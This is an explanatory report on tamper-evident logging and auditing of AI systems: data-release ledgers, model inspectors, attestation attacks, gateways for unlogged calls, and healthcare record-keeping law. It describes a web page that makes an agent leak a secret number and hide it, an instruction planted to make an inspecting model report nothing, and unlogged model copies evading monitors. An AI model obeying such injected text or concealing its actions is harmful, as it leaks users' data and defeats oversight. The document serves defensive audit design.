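An AI agent has to send data out of the protected machine to search the web and call booking systems. The supplier may also need some information to diagnose failures or detect misuse. CORDE allows data derived from a user, including summaries and search queries, to leave only after a ledger has recorded its exact contents, its recipient and the stated reason. The user can read these records, called declarations.

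The agent and the ledger run in separate protected machines. Before sending a web search, the agent's software submits a declaration to the ledger. The ledger commits the declaration, making it a permanent part of the log, and sends a confirmation. The software sends the search only after it receives the confirmation.

The agent's software, written in Rust, labels all data derived from a user. Functions that send data out accept only data with a second label, which the software attaches after the ledger's confirmation. Each declared item can leave only once. A separate program looks for other ways data could leave, such as being written to a file. It checked 41,622 low-level statements in under eight minutes. This check does not cover the model server or several connecting components, so reviewers have to examine them by hand.

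Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with an agent that leaks a secret after reading a web page. The user gives the agent a confidential reference number and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's page contains an instruction to send the number to another address and not to mention it. The agent obeys, and its answer gives only the opening hours. CORDE does not prevent the leak, but the user finds the number in the declarations and can ask for an investigation.

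### Numbered records and a fixed ledger key

A user who asks for all their declarations has to know that none is missing. CORDE numbers each user's records consecutively and signs each one together with its number. The user's request includes a fresh random number, and the ledger replies with a signed snapshot containing that random number and the number of the user's latest record.

Suppose the snapshot gives 40 as the latest record. If the supplier withholds record 17, the user sees a gap, and if it withholds the last record, the user's records stop at 39. The supplier can't pass off last week's snapshot as today's, because the random number would be wrong.

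These checks alone would not prevent a split view. A supplier could run two genuine ledgers, have the agent declare a leak to one, and show the user the other. Both ledgers would pass attestation because both run the approved software.

CORDE prevents this by giving each ledger its own permanent key pair, generated inside the protected machine. Before sending any data, the user checks which ledger key the agent's machine is using. The approved software cannot switch to another ledger. When the user later reads the declarations, the signatures on them must trace back to the same key. CORDE can do without witnesses only because the user trusts the hardware instead.

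Stored conversations need the same protection, since another machine may reopen them while the user is offline. The ledger therefore holds the key to them and releases it only to machines that run the approved software and report to that ledger.

### How CORDE performed

Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran each task once with CORDE and once on a similar protected machine without declarations.

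| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds |
| Tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |

CORDE added 0.44% to the average time per task. This overhead is low partly because the model was slow. Declarations took about 0.8 seconds per task, which would add about 5% if a faster model made the same calls in 15 seconds. The agent completed only 13.28% of the tasks, but it failed equally often without CORDE, so the declarations did not cause the failures.

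The servers that received the agent's tool requests recorded 13,402, and each matched exactly one declaration. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, the corresponding requests did not leave the machine. These tests are good evidence that the prototype works as designed, but they do not prove that requests cannot leave the machine some other way.

The ledger ran as three synchronised copies and could commit about 880 declarations a second. If each of the hospital's 12,000 daily calls led to as many tool calls as an AppWorld task, the ledger could record a day's declarations in about four minutes.

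### A supplier that fears detection

CORDE's guarantees assume that the supplier will not do anything users could notice, because it would lose their trust. Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier could declare data in an encrypted form that only the supplier can read, so the user would see that data had left but not what it contained.

Fear of detection also depends on someone checking the declarations. At AppWorld's rate, the hospital would receive about 222,000 a day, so it would need software to search them for patient numbers and unfamiliar recipients. Fear of detection is an even weaker assumption for an intelligence agency that runs its own system, since it has no customers to lose.

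A supplier could also destroy the evidence and call it an accident. If too many copies of the ledger crash at once, CORDE cannot recover it, and a replacement ledger has a different key. Users would get an error but could not tell whether the crash was deliberate. The hospital can protect itself by downloading its signed declarations every day.

CORDE is also not a complete audit log, because an answer that goes only to the user needs no declaration. A designer could extend the declaration requirement to these answers, so that no draft reached a clinician until the ledger had recorded the call. The log would then cover every call made through the approved software, but not calls that bypass it.

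### A model as the inspector

Checking whether intelligence summaries omit warnings about unreliable sources takes judgement, but the inspector may not be allowed to read the sources. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes that a language model inside trusted hardware read them instead. The inspector may ask the model a limited number of questions, and it can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

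For the intelligence agency, an audit would work as follows:

1. The agency hashes every file, signs the list of hashes and gives it to the protected software.
2. The inspector checks the hardware's attestation and sends a question.
3. The model searches the files and reads those it needs. The software stops the audit if a file no longer matches its hash.
4. The software and the agency each add every request and reply to a hash chain, and both sign it.
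5. The inspector receives a signed answer without an explanation. The model's detailed reasoning goes into a report encrypted with the agency's key.

A reply with four possible values carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to copy a 256-bit encryption key. But an NHS number takes only about 30 bits and a yes-or-no diagnosis takes one, so the limit protects long documents much better than short facts. The limit also applies per session, so a second session would allow another 80 bits.

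Rowstron tested the idea on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The processor lacked the necessary security features, so Rowstron simulated the trusted hardware and its attestation. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran outside the simulated hardware, so its provider could see whatever the model read. A classified network would need a model that runs entirely inside the trusted hardware, and Rowstron expects smaller local models to be less capable.

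For each paper, the system had to decide whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the published results. When Rowstron substituted a paper chosen at random, the system answered "no" to both questions for all 21 sets of code. With the correct papers, it gave a few unexpected answers, which seemed right when Rowstron inspected them.

Three other questions were only about the code, such as whether it was complete and tested. Substituting the wrong paper should not have affected those answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron regards most of these 18 as borderline cases.

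### When the inspecting model errs

A wrong answer carries the same valid signature as a right one. The inspector is given no reasons for the answer, so has little chance of noticing the mistake. Asking the question again in different words might expose a borderline judgement, but would use another question from the budget. Rewording would not help if the model misread the same passage every time. The inspector could estimate how often this happens by first testing the model on files with known faults.

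The agency might also cause an error deliberately, for example by planting an instruction in a file that tells the model to report no problems. Rowstron accepts that the system cannot reliably prevent this and relies instead on the evidence left by the planted file, which is on the signed list and in the signed chain.

However, the detailed record of the audit is encrypted with the agency's own key, so the inspector would need the agency's cooperation or a court order to read the proof that the agency had cheated. Encrypting a second copy for a group of independent key holders would solve this. The key holders could open their copy both at random and after a suspicious answer, and a person with the right clearance could check whether the model interpreted the files correctly.

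### Safety checks without stored prompts

Detecting misuse gives suppliers their own reason to examine customers' prompts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention for business customers who want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. For these customers, its safety systems could judge only one interaction at a time.

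OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a way around this called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards or an agent that continues after a user tells it to stop. The content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys the customer controls.

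If the system finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content in an appeal. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

The August announcement does not mention attestation, so going by that description, customers have to trust OpenAI about what the signals contain. In November, OpenAI began testing a companion feature, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that it processes prompts in "attested confidential environments". Anthropic's new scheme instead stores data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys and sends alerts directly to the customer, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

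Shiina and colleagues point out that many limited signals can together disclose a lot, as repeated audit questions can. CORDE could at least record each signal where the customer can read it. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because each one changes the measurement, and someone has to review the new version before customers can rely on it.

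A supplier that retains nothing also has no second record to contradict a hospital that falsifies its log. The supplier could avoid this by sending a signed, salted commitment for each call to an independent log, which would hold evidence of the call but no readable prompts.

### The cost on current GPUs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown by running the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

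| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts, well-configured software | About 1% to 3% |
| Answering prompts, software as shipped | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Protected mode slows the GPU mainly through encrypted communication and barely affects its calculations. Sending one instruction to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and generating a word can take well over a hundred instructions. In a simulation, protected mode took 2.41 times as long as unprotected mode when the processor sent the instructions one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as a single prepared batch.

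A hospital's supplier could therefore protect every call, not only a sample. The study did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection can withstand an attack.

### Approved software with holes in it

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is secure. Miller describes two recent failures at companies that sell protected inference. In one, intruders breached a Phala server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Proper use of the trusted hardware should have stopped them.

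At NEAR AI, the weakness was in software inside the protected machine. An administrative function had no password, and a bug in another component let outside requests reach it. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used these two flaws to run malicious code. A measurement taken at startup would not reveal code that arrived later. Volunteer reviewers had reported the missing password in August but had not found the rest of the attack path.

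Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, in 2025. A hospital that relies on attestation should therefore ask who reviewed the approved version, and how thoroughly.

### TEE.fail

Physical access makes a more fundamental attack possible. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's memory and processor and records the traffic. They built it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

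The processor encrypts the recorded traffic, but it does so deterministically, the same weakness that exposed patients' details in encrypted databases. When Intel's software signs an attestation report, it looks up values in a small table, and the sequence of lookups depends on the secret key. The researchers learned which ciphertext belonged to each value, then worked out the key from the sequence of lookups.

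The key came from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. The researchers could use it to sign reports for software running unprotected on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers also passed off an NVIDIA report from one computer as coming from another, and ran a language-model service unprotected while it passed NVIDIA's attestation.

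AMD's processors are vulnerable too. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, the AMD technology that CORDE's ledger ran on. They did not attack CORDE, but an operator who obtained its ledger key could sign a snapshot that ended just before an embarrassing declaration, and that snapshot would pass all the user's checks.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products do not protect against physical attacks of this kind. It lists several generations of server processors as affected, including the Xeon 6 family used in the B200 measurements. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so they will remain vulnerable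 for as long as they are in use.

### When the operator owns the building

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its data centre, but it does not suit an audit of someone who has physical access to the servers.

| Where the machine stands | Who could attach a device | Value of attestation to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| An independent cloud company's data centre | The cloud company's staff | Good evidence against both the hospital and the model's supplier |
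| The supplier's data centre | The supplier | Good evidence against the hospital, weak against the supplier |
| The hospital's server room | The hospital | Weak evidence against the hospital |
| A military site | The armed force or agency that runs it | Weak evidence against that force or agency |

Someone can forge a report with a key from any vulnerable processor, so guarding the audited machine is not enough. A hospital could buy a second-hand server, extract its key at leisure and use it to sign reports about a machine that has no protection.

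Auditors can block this by accepting reports only from a list of particular processors in known, secure places. Chuang and colleagues write that some blockchain services are already introducing such lists, and checks that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. The list is only as reliable as whoever compiles it, so a cloud company can vouch for its own data centre, but a list that an operator makes of its own machines would be worthless to an auditor.

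If the machine has to stay in the operator's building, as it usually must on classified networks, the inspector should supply it, seal it and return to check the seals. Sealing a machine the operator already owns would not protect its key if the operator had already extracted it.

Other safeguards limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. Log heads that witnesses have signed still protect the earlier entries, but the thief could add false entries from then on and read new prompts. Proofs of inference for a random sample of calls could expose a substituted model, even if the operator has taken the hardware apart.

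## Finding events that were never logged

If a clinician gets a draft through a connection that bypasses the logging software, the log has no entry for it. An auditor then has nothing to decrypt or compare, and every check on the other entries still succeeds.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that this problem is unavoidable by comparing two possible histories. In one, the assistant made two calls and a clinician approved both. In the other, it also made a third call without approval, and the hospital left that call out of the log. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot tell which happened. The paper cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries in the log an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

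An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the log. The right kind depends on how the entry went missing.

| What happened | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the call | A department connects its own tool to the model | A gateway that every call must pass through |
| The newest entries disappeared | The server crashes, or someone cuts off the end of the log | Saving each entry before releasing the answer, and numbered receipts |
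| A second, unlogged copy was running | An agency runs the same model on a spare server | Comparison with network traffic and GPU use |
| Logging failed only under load | Several programs write to the log at once | Locking the file, and testing at busy times |

### Saving the entry before the answer

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a moment before saving it to disk. If the machine loses power in that moment, the log loses the entry, even though the clinician may already have the draft.

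*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a prototype that can hold back each decision about an AI request until the record is on disk. It then issues a signed receipt that gives the entry's number and states whether the record is safely stored. If a write fails, the software stops rather than skip a number. When it restarts, it checks that the numbers form an unbroken sequence.

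| When the software answers | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After writing to memory | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| After saving to disk | 16 milliseconds | About 242 |

These figures come from one computer handling four requests at a time, without network delays. The hospital's clinicians would not notice a 16-millisecond delay. At 242 entries a second, the log could record a day's calls in 50 seconds.

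Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested the same principle by causing failures. Shaw's system decides whether an AI agent may make each tool call, and saves the decision in a hash chain before returning it. Across 70 test runs, Shaw crashed the database, froze it, cut its network connection and filled its disk, among other faults. Each of the 125,112 decisions the system returned was in the chain exactly once.

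Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk. In five crashes, the log lost its entries for seven decisions that clients had already received, yet all five shortened chains passed verification. The hospital should therefore check this setting, because a system that appears to save each entry before releasing the decision may not be doing so.

Saving first can cause the opposite error, an entry for something that never happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer even though the chain contained a decision for each of them. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An entry showing that the assistant was allowed to book an appointment therefore doesn't prove that it made the booking.

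The database also has to be close by. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, the system returned only about one decision a second. If the hospital's assistant made tool calls as often as the agent in the CORDE tests, it would need 2.6 decisions a second on average.

Both designs assume the operator is honest. A dishonest hospital could save an entry, issue the receipt and later restore an older copy of the log. Numbered receipts expose this if someone outside the hospital keeps them. If a patient's app holds receipt 9,000 and the log ends at 8,990, the log is missing at least ten entries.

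### Losing entries under load

Two programs that write to the same file at once can overwrite each other's entries. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system that divides an agent's work between a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. When the test cases ran one after another, the log was complete. When several programs wrote at once, it lost entries:

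| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing fixed this by locking the file during each write, writing each entry in a single operation and waiting for the disk to finish. The log then lost no entries in five repetitions with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

In a related fault, the software that read the log silently skipped damaged lines, so nobody would have known that entries were missing unless a separate check counted those lines. If a hospital later built its hash chain from such a file, the chain would be valid but incomplete.

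A hospital would miss this kind of failure if it tested its log with one call at a time. It could instead send 1,000 marked test calls during a busy hour and count the resulting log entries. The losses are especially serious because they occur in the busiest periods, when clinicians may have the least time to check drafts.

### A gateway for every call

Careful saving doesn't help if a call never reaches the logging software. The hospital can prevent this by blocking every network route to the model except one gateway, which records each call. The gateway can also withhold the model's answer until the log has issued a receipt, much as CORDE withholds data until its ledger has recorded a declaration.

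Someone other than the team that runs the assistant should control the gateway. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log contains three outgoing emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The log's signatures and hash chain are valid. The fourth email does not prove that the agent took an unlogged action, because a person may have used the same account. The gateway therefore has to record which program sent each message.

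An auditor should compare the gateway's record with the log in both directions. A call that appears only at the gateway suggests an omission, and an entry that appears only in the log may be false. The action coverage rate, a term used by Nian and colleagues, is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. The auditor needs the gateway's count to calculate it. If the gateway counted 12,000 calls and the log has entries for 11,700 of them, the rate is 97.5%.

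### Proving an omission without revealing it

A patient whose app holds a receipt can show it to a regulator if the log is missing the entry. But the receipt might reveal which clinic the patient visited. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to prove that a log omits an entry without revealing which one. The method was designed for website certificates, where reporting a missing certificate would reveal what someone had been browsing.

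Suppose the patient's receipt is from 14:07:10. The log's entry 8,411 is from 14:07:04 and entry 8,412 is from 14:07:15. If the log is in order of time, the missing entry should be between them, but their numbers leave no room for it. The protocol proves this as follows:

1. The log keeper signs values that tie each entry's hash to its number and its time. Each receipt carries a similar signature for its own time.
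2. The patient's app finds the two entries on either side of the receipt's time.
3. It sends the regulator commitments to the two numbers and all three times, with a zero-knowledge proof that the log keeper signed the matching values.
4. It proves that the numbers are consecutive and that the receipt's time falls between the other two.

If *x* and *z* are the neighbouring entries and *y* is the missing one, the last step proves that

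*I*(*z*) = *I*(*x*) + 1 and *T*(*x*) < *T*(*y*) < *T*(*z*)

where *I* is an entry's number and *T* its time. The neighbours have to stay hidden too, because their times would let the regulator match the complaint to an appointment list.

The proof takes up 333 kilobytes. Eskandarian and colleagues estimated that a laptop would take 5.0 seconds to make it and 2.3 seconds to check it, though their summary gives three seconds for checking. Most of that time is spent on seven signature proofs, which they estimated by measuring one and multiplying. These figures don't depend on the size of the log.

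The method needs unique times and strict ordering. Without them, a log could contain the entry in another position and still appear to omit it. The tested version also uses RSA signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge.

Secrecy makes the complaint harder to investigate, since the regulator learns that an entry is missing but not which one. In a variant of the protocol, the patient also reveals the receipt's hash, so that anyone who later sees the same receipt can recognise it. A hospital could then work out who had complained, because it issued the receipt. Neither version helps with a call that bypassed the log, because nobody would have a receipt for it.

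### Counts from outside the log

An unlogged second copy of the system produces no receipts and may not use the gateway, but it still leaves traces in records kept for other reasons.

| Independent record | What a mismatch could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's bill | Calls to the rented model that are not in the log | Calls to a different supplier |
| Prescriptions and signed notes | AI-drafted documents with no logged call | Drafts that clinicians discarded |
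| Network traffic | Connections to an unapproved model | A model running on the user's own machine |
| GPU hours | More computing than the logged calls need | Small amounts of extra use |

Suppose the intelligence agency logs 2,000 summaries a day and each takes 30 seconds of GPU time, or about 17 GPU hours in total. If the GPUs were busy for 24 GPU hours in total that day, the inspector should ask about the other seven. But if the time per summary normally varies by 10%, about 200 unlogged summaries a day could go unnoticed.

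Inspectors can measure electricity use without relying on the operator's software. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre's power use and proposes a detector that looks for the regular rhythm of AI training in readings from an external meter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for hidden training in the current that a GPU draws. This monitor can fail without warning if its reference data are wrong. For example, if inspectors accidentally include training in their samples of declared work, the monitor will classify training as normal. Both methods look for training, so a second copy of the summariser would be harder to spot because it does the same kind of work as the declared one.

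If no single counter covers every action, an auditor can estimate the missing ones from the overlap between incomplete records. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose the assistant's logs contain 900 bookings. The appointment system still shows 600 of its bookings, because people changed or cancelled the rest, and 540 appear in both records. The logs therefore caught 90% of the bookings that are still visible. If they caught the same share of all bookings, the total is

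900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000

The two records together show 960 different bookings, so about 40 are in neither.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this on replayed agent sessions while deliberately interrupting the logging. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting all of them as failures gives 269 of 300. The estimate depended on a record of a different kind, here the final state of the system. With only the two activity logs, which failed together, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs.

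Theodoro lists six conditions for relying on the estimate, including exact matching of records and at least two logs that itemise every route an action can take. The hardest to guarantee is that lost actions are as likely as others to leave a trace in the final state. In one simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no such trace. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning. A hospital could cause this error by leaving out selected calls. The method is therefore better suited to estimating accidental losses than to detecting fraud.

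### What a thorough audit would demand

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls the need to rule out important omissions the "completeness problem". It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. The levels differ greatly in how well they can detect something a company has left out.

| Level | Evidence | What it could find |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks with one system and limited internal information | Obvious faults, with the company's statements taken largely on trust |
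| AAL-2 | Months of access to documents, log samples and staff | Careless practice, but not undisclosed systems |
| AAL-3 | Years of monitoring, with access to all models and records of computing use | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs throughout, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs and inference jobs |

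An agency's second copy of its summariser would be a small inference job, so an auditor could reliably find it only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-4 was infeasible in January 2026 and would be possible by late 2027 only with heavy investment. Their rough cost estimates run from $300,000 for the simplest audit to several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, which few hospitals could afford for one assistant.

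One of their much cheaper proposals is to reward whistleblowers who report undisclosed computing. This suits the case of the second copy well, because an engineer who set up an unlogged server knows about it even if it uses little electricity. Another is for auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

### Stopping or continuing when logging fails

A system that must log every call needs a rule for calls it can't log, and Shaw's system offers two. Under the fail-closed rule, the agent's software refuses the call. Under the fail-open rule, the software lets the call proceed but first saves a gap marker on its own machine, recording that the call ran without a logged decision.

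Shaw tested both rules with 17,810 calls, crashing parts of the system in most of the runs. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded approval, and every fail-open call left a decision, a gap marker or both. The system defaults to fail-open, so an operator that wants the stricter fail-closed rule has to choose it.

Stopping the assistant harms the people who need it at that moment. The harm is small for visit notes, because clinicians can write them by hand, but it could be serious if staff had come to rely on the assistant for urgent warnings. Anyone who could break the log could also make the hospital stop the assistant.

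If the assistant continues without logging, this harms whoever needs the evidence later. A patient injured during the outage might be unable to show what the assistant had advised, while the hospital could benefit from the missing record. A dishonest operator could deliberately cause the failure before doing something it wanted to hide. An armed force faces the same choice whenever a unit loses its connection.

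While logging is down, the hospital could let the assistant keep drafting notes, which a clinician reads and signs, but block it from booking appointments or ordering tests. It should also limit how long drafting can continue without logging, since an average of about 500 drafts go unrecorded each hour.

The rules should also specify whether a gap in the log counts against the organisation being audited. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that when an auditor finds no record of an approval because the log for that hour is lost, the auditor should report the lost log as a fault in its own right rather than a violation. This is fair to an honest hospital, but a dishonest one could benefit from losing a log if the penalty for that is smaller than the penalty for the violation it hides. A regulator could remove that advantage by making the penalty for an unexplained gap at least as large.

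## Use in healthcare

A regulator can penalise a hospital for a gap in its log only if a rule required the log. US and EU law both require records of what certain health systems do, but most of these rules do not require proof that the records are unaltered.

### What the law requires

HIPAA's Security Rule applies to US hospitals and to the companies that handle patient data for them. *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, in the eCFR, the government's online text, as of July 2026, requires them to use mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information. The rule on audit controls does not specify what a log entry must contain or how to protect it from changes. It does require someone to examine the activity, so a hospital does not comply if nobody reads its logs.

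A separate standard in the same section requires hospitals to protect health information from improper alteration or destruction. It includes a mechanism for confirming that nobody has altered the information, but this part is "addressable", meaning that a hospital that finds the mechanism unreasonable in its circumstances may document why and use a suitable alternative. The standard does not mention logs, but it should cover a log entry that contains a patient's notes, because that entry is itself health information. The case for covering an entry that records only that a program started at 14:07 is weaker.

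The US health department has moved its target for finalising stricter HIPAA rules from May 2026 to July 2027, and that date could also change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

21 CFR Part 11 comes closer to requiring tamper evidence. It covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as drug trial records, so it would apply to the hospital's assistant only if the assistant helped produce such records. The regulation, as published on eCFR, requires systems that can detect "invalid or altered records" and keep secure, time-stamped audit trails. Changes must not obscure earlier versions, and the trail must be kept as long as the record it concerns, according to *FDA 21 CFR Part 11*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service.

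But Part 11 does not require hashes or outside witnesses. An audit trail in a database that hospital staff administer could satisfy the rule, even if a determined administrator could rewrite the trail. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025) adds that the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some of the audit-trail provisions.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, and it does not mention tamper evidence. Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum for organisations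 that use the systems, such as hospitals.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. An assistant that suggests when a patient should return may count as a medical device, while one that only tidies up notes may not.

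Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy an assistant in 2027 and run it for years without the logs the Act describes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would amend the AI Act's list of product laws, so the rules for devices may change again.

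| Rule | What it requires | Tamper evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA audit controls | Recording and examining activity | Not for logs as such | In force |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Secure, time-stamped audit trails | Systems must be able to detect altered records, by any method | In force, with some enforcement discretion |
| EU AI Act | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

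### MedLog

The law leaves hospitals to decide what an entry should contain. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a common format called MedLog, modelled on syslog, the protocol that computer networks use to report events. Each use of a model creates one record with nine fields:

1. **Header:** the time, the server and an event number.
2. **Model:** its version, with references to its documentation.
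3. **User:** the person or program that called the model.
4. **Target:** usually the patient.
5. **Inputs:** the prompt or measurements, or a pointer to them if they are large.
6. **Internal artifacts:** retrieved documents, reasoning text or confidence estimates.
7. **Outputs:** what the clinician or patient saw.
8. **Outcomes:** what happened afterwards, where anyone can find out.
9. **Feedback:** ratings or comments from users.

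The software sends the first five fields when the call begins and adds the others under the same event number as they become available, so a call that crashes halfway still leaves a record.

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog with four quite different systems.

| Place | What the AI did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
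| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extracted data from notes for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In Bern, clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the records, 16.5% of all alarms came within the first hour after admission, and these were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending first-hour alarms to doctors.

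The Bern records also showed that the model gave lower risk scores when laboratory results were old, a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average score was 0.18 if their last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The model was partly using a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor could therefore be reassured by a score that had fallen because the data were old. Earlier evaluations of the model had not shown the size of this effect because they left out periods with missing measurements.

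In New York, the model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so this error barely affected its overall accuracy. The model also became less accurate during heat waves, floods and storms.

In the Vietnamese log, the software created a record only when the model estimated the probability of severe tetanus at above 50%. An auditor can use these records to study false alarms, but not to count the times a patient got worse without an alarm.

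MedLog is a recording standard that does not include cryptographic verification. Noori and colleagues require encryption and access controls but describe no hash chain, signed log head or outside witness. The use of pointers is a further weakness. The Bern records pointed to cells in the hospital's database, so anyone who changed a cell would also change what appeared to have been recorded. Storing a salted hash of the value beside each pointer would expose the change.

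Comparing hospitals privately also remains future work. Noori and colleagues write that it will require techniques such as multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption, which none of the four trials used.

### DeepMind's Verifiable Data Audit

In March 2017, years before MedLog, Google's AI company DeepMind announced a log with cryptographic verification. DeepMind was processing patient data for NHS hospitals at the time. Suleyman and Laurie (2017) described a plan to let those hospitals check what the company did with the data in *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit*. Ben Laurie also co-authored the Certificate Transparency standard.

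DeepMind already kept an ordinary log of its contact with patient information. It planned to also add an entry to a special ledger each time it interacted with the data, according to AHA Health Tech's *Google's DeepMind developing blockchain-like tech to track health data*. Hospitals, and eventually patients, could then see in real time where and how DeepMind used the data. The ledger was meant to reveal, for example, whether DeepMind had started using care records for unapproved research.

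DeepMind imagined a service that would give "mathematical assurance" about each piece of data, so that nothing could be falsified or omitted, and that any organisation would be free to copy. Hash trees could have exposed entries falsified after they were logged, but not omissions, because the ledger would have held only the interactions that DeepMind's own software sent to it.

Digital Health News' *Google's DeepMind building health data audit tool to counter transparency fears* reported that DeepMind would develop the tool in 2017. In July of that year, DeepMind (2017) still mentioned the audit as a way to "go further in future". In October, the privacy campaign group medConfidential (2017) called the project "vital for AI safety at scale" in a letter to the Partnership on AI, an industry body.

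DeepMind does not appear to have released a working system or the open-source code, or to have publicly explained why not, so it is unclear how much it built. The project depended on the goodwill of the company it was supposed to check. A hospital that wants a verifiable log from a supplier should make it a condition of the contract, with a delivery date.

### A design for the hospital

The invented hospital could combine MedLog's fields with the protections from earlier sections. For each call:

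1. The request goes through a gateway, which is the only network route to the model. A different team from the one responsible for the assistant runs it.
2. The gateway writes the full record in MedLog's nine fields and encrypts it with a new key. It splits the key among the hospital's privacy officer and the four outside holders named earlier, and any three of the five can open the entry.
3. It also creates an evidence item of the kind Kao describes, with a separate salt for each field.
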